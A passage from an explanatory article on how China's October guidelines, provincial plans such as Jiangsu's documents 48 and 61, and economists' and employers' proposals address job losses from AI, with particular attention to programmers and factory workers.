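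Treating factory workers and programmers differently is defensible. A 50-year-old garment worker with little schooling has fewer alternatives than a programmer, and one factory closing can put a whole town in difficulty. Software cuts are spread over thousands of offices, so the mechanism for dealing with mass unemployment, which the guidelines extend to AI, may never be used for programmers, even if the industry loses more jobs than several factory towns combined.

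Mário Centeno, a former governor of Portugal's central bank, thinks the risk has shifted to more skilled workers. He said that countries had spent decades sending young people to university to learn programming, and that demand for programmers had suddenly weakened. He compared them with American physicists after the space race, who faced unemployment and lower pay in the 1970s until they moved into other work, according to *China Youth Daily*'s *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期* (2026). The newspaper said the guidelines were meant to help workers respond earlier, not to slow the technology down, which is accurate for software.

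The business newspaper Yicai was more optimistic in its editorial *先立后破，为人工智能应用破局营造可控边界* (2026). It argued, without giving figures, that AI had reached software first without replacing engineers on a large scale, and that programmers had been the most eager to use it and would be among the first to benefit. Headcounts published by large companies fit the claim about replacement reasonably well, but the weaker demand for beginners doesn't fit the claim that programmers would benefit early.

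The general measures still cover programmers. Companies in any industry can use the buffer period, and the promised surveys should track changes in jobs and skills. The General Office also told officials to make employers respect rest time and to act against algorithms that discriminate or invade privacy. These instructions could help programmers whose employers use software to count their tokens, though the guidelines don't mention the practice, and the limits on working hours were already law.

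### Proposals from economists and employers

The economist Cai Fang doesn't expect the present lull in the figures to last, and thinks letting the labour market adjust by itself would be too slow and too harmful. He wants the government to steer AI towards making workers more capable and to give people more equal access to it. He also wants support for industries such as services, where productivity is low but lower prices would attract many more customers. These industries, which might include elderly care, could employ a lot of people, though a programmer who moved into one would probably take a large pay cut.

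Cai's proposal for broader social security addresses the problem of proof more directly. He argues that protection should cover everybody because it is becoming harder to tell whether someone lost a job through personal circumstances or an economy-wide shock. Officials would then not have to decide whether AI caused a job loss. Universal protection costs more, and the guidelines don't specify who would pay for it.

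Wei Qijia, of the government's State Information Center, favors restraining AI that replaces people without benefiting society (*国办发文定调！缓解AI就业替代，解法有哪些*, 2026). The idea makes sense for a chatbot that saves a company a little money and leaves its customers worse off. It would be very hard to apply to software, because the same AI agent can clear a backlog of security flaws at one company and only cut the wage bill at another.

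Two labour scholars, Zhang Yun (张蕴) and Yang Weiguo, propose forecasting which skills employers will need and paying companies to lay off fewer people, according to Yicai's *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？* (2026). China already refunds part of the unemployment insurance contributions of companies that make few layoffs. Such a subsidy also goes to companies that weren't planning layoffs, and to those that stop hiring and let their workforce shrink as people leave.

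Zhang Ying treats job losses from AI as an external cost. The company keeps the savings while workers and the public budget pay for retraining and lost income, so the company should bear part of the cost. This is a good argument for requiring companies to contribute, which the guidelines don't do. But a charge on AI layoffs would give companies another reason to call them something else. A charge on all layoffs would avoid that but make employers more hesitant to hire.

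JD.com, which is far richer than most employers, announced its own programme in June. It said it would send 700,000 manual workers in batches to more than 120 vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. Zhang notes that robot maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 of these workers.

Mark Pearson, a senior labour official at the OECD, emphasises consultation and training when companies introduce AI. In an OECD survey, 89% of employees at companies that had provided training thought AI had raised productivity, compared with 69% at companies that had not. Well-run companies may be more likely to both train staff and choose useful tools, so the training probably explains only part of the gap. The survey result also concerns productivity, and workers can lose their jobs even when their team becomes more productive.

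Yicai reports that many employers are unsure whether to include AI use in staff appraisals, because staff may waste tokens if it counts and may not use the tools if it doesn't. Wu Wenqi, head of personnel for Greater China at the American network-equipment company Cisco, said Cisco had never included it. The company looks at overall use and shares good examples, and its system shows staff their remaining allowance when they ask something complicated. This approach would be a relief to staff at companies that rank them by token use, but it costs little and doesn't limit job cuts.

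### Jiangsu and other local trials

Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province north of Shanghai, mentioned a buffer period before the central government did. In September its government issued document 48, which proposes to "explore" both a buffer period and a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries. 中国新闻周刊 calls the document one of the earliest in the country to include these ideas. The document also sets up a regular survey of AI's effect on jobs.

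The province hasn't published a minimum rate or explained what it would measure. A factory might have ten production steps, with 60 of its 100 workers doing one of them, sewing. If the rule required people to carry out at least half the steps, the factory could automate sewing and four others and still comply with 40 workers or fewer. A minimum share of working hours would protect more jobs, but it would also make the factory more expensive to run than a competitor in the next province. The owner might then move production or close the line, which neither rule could prevent.

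Such a minimum would be even harder to define in software. At the Shenzhen company that requires AI to write at least 80% of its code, people still decide what to build and check the result, so their participation could be counted as 20% or 100%. Jiangsu hasn't proposed a minimum for software. In August its industry department issued a three-year plan to bring AI into industrial software "in all respects", according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Action Plan for Developing “AI+” Industrial Software in Jiangsu Issued* (2026). The same tension between promoting AI and protecting jobs therefore exists within one province.

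Jiangsu plans to provide 3 million subsidised training places by 2030, a million of them in AI, *Xinhua Daily* reports in *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (2026). The province also plans 200,000 government-supported jobs a year for graduates, one of the few measures aimed at people whom companies never hired.

In *安居乐业共美好* (2026), the magazine *Banyuetan* (半月谈) describes how Liu, an assembly worker in Suzhou, learned to adjust robots in the evenings after his day shifts on the production line. He moved into equipment maintenance and now earns nearly 20% more. His new job was similar to his old one and in the same factory district, so the change was much easier than it would be for a front-end developer who wanted to design systems for insurers.

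Shanghai offers a 40-hour course for people who present AI products, with at most half of it online. Shenzhen wants the leading company in each of its training partnerships to bring in at least five other companies, which together with it would offer at least 300 jobs. Neither scheme is specifically for people who have lost their jobs to AI.

By late November Jiangsu was still only exploring its buffer period, according to *Banyuetan*. On 5 December the province published a new five-year employment plan, *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划* (2026), as document 61. The plan makes the effect on jobs part of the assessment of risks to social stability, which local officials take seriously. The province will also monitor wage payments, job advertisements and electricity use for early signs of trouble, and track companies' staffing so that it can respond to large layoffs. Electricity use won't show that a software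 company has replaced junior staff with an AI agent, though it may reveal an idle factory.

No company seems to have announced a formal buffer period under the October guidelines, and the government doesn't appear to have published results from the promised surveys, though six weeks is a short time for either. Zhang Ying expects the labour and planning authorities to turn job assessments into practical requirements within one or two years, and advises companies to start keeping records now of how each AI project affects jobs.
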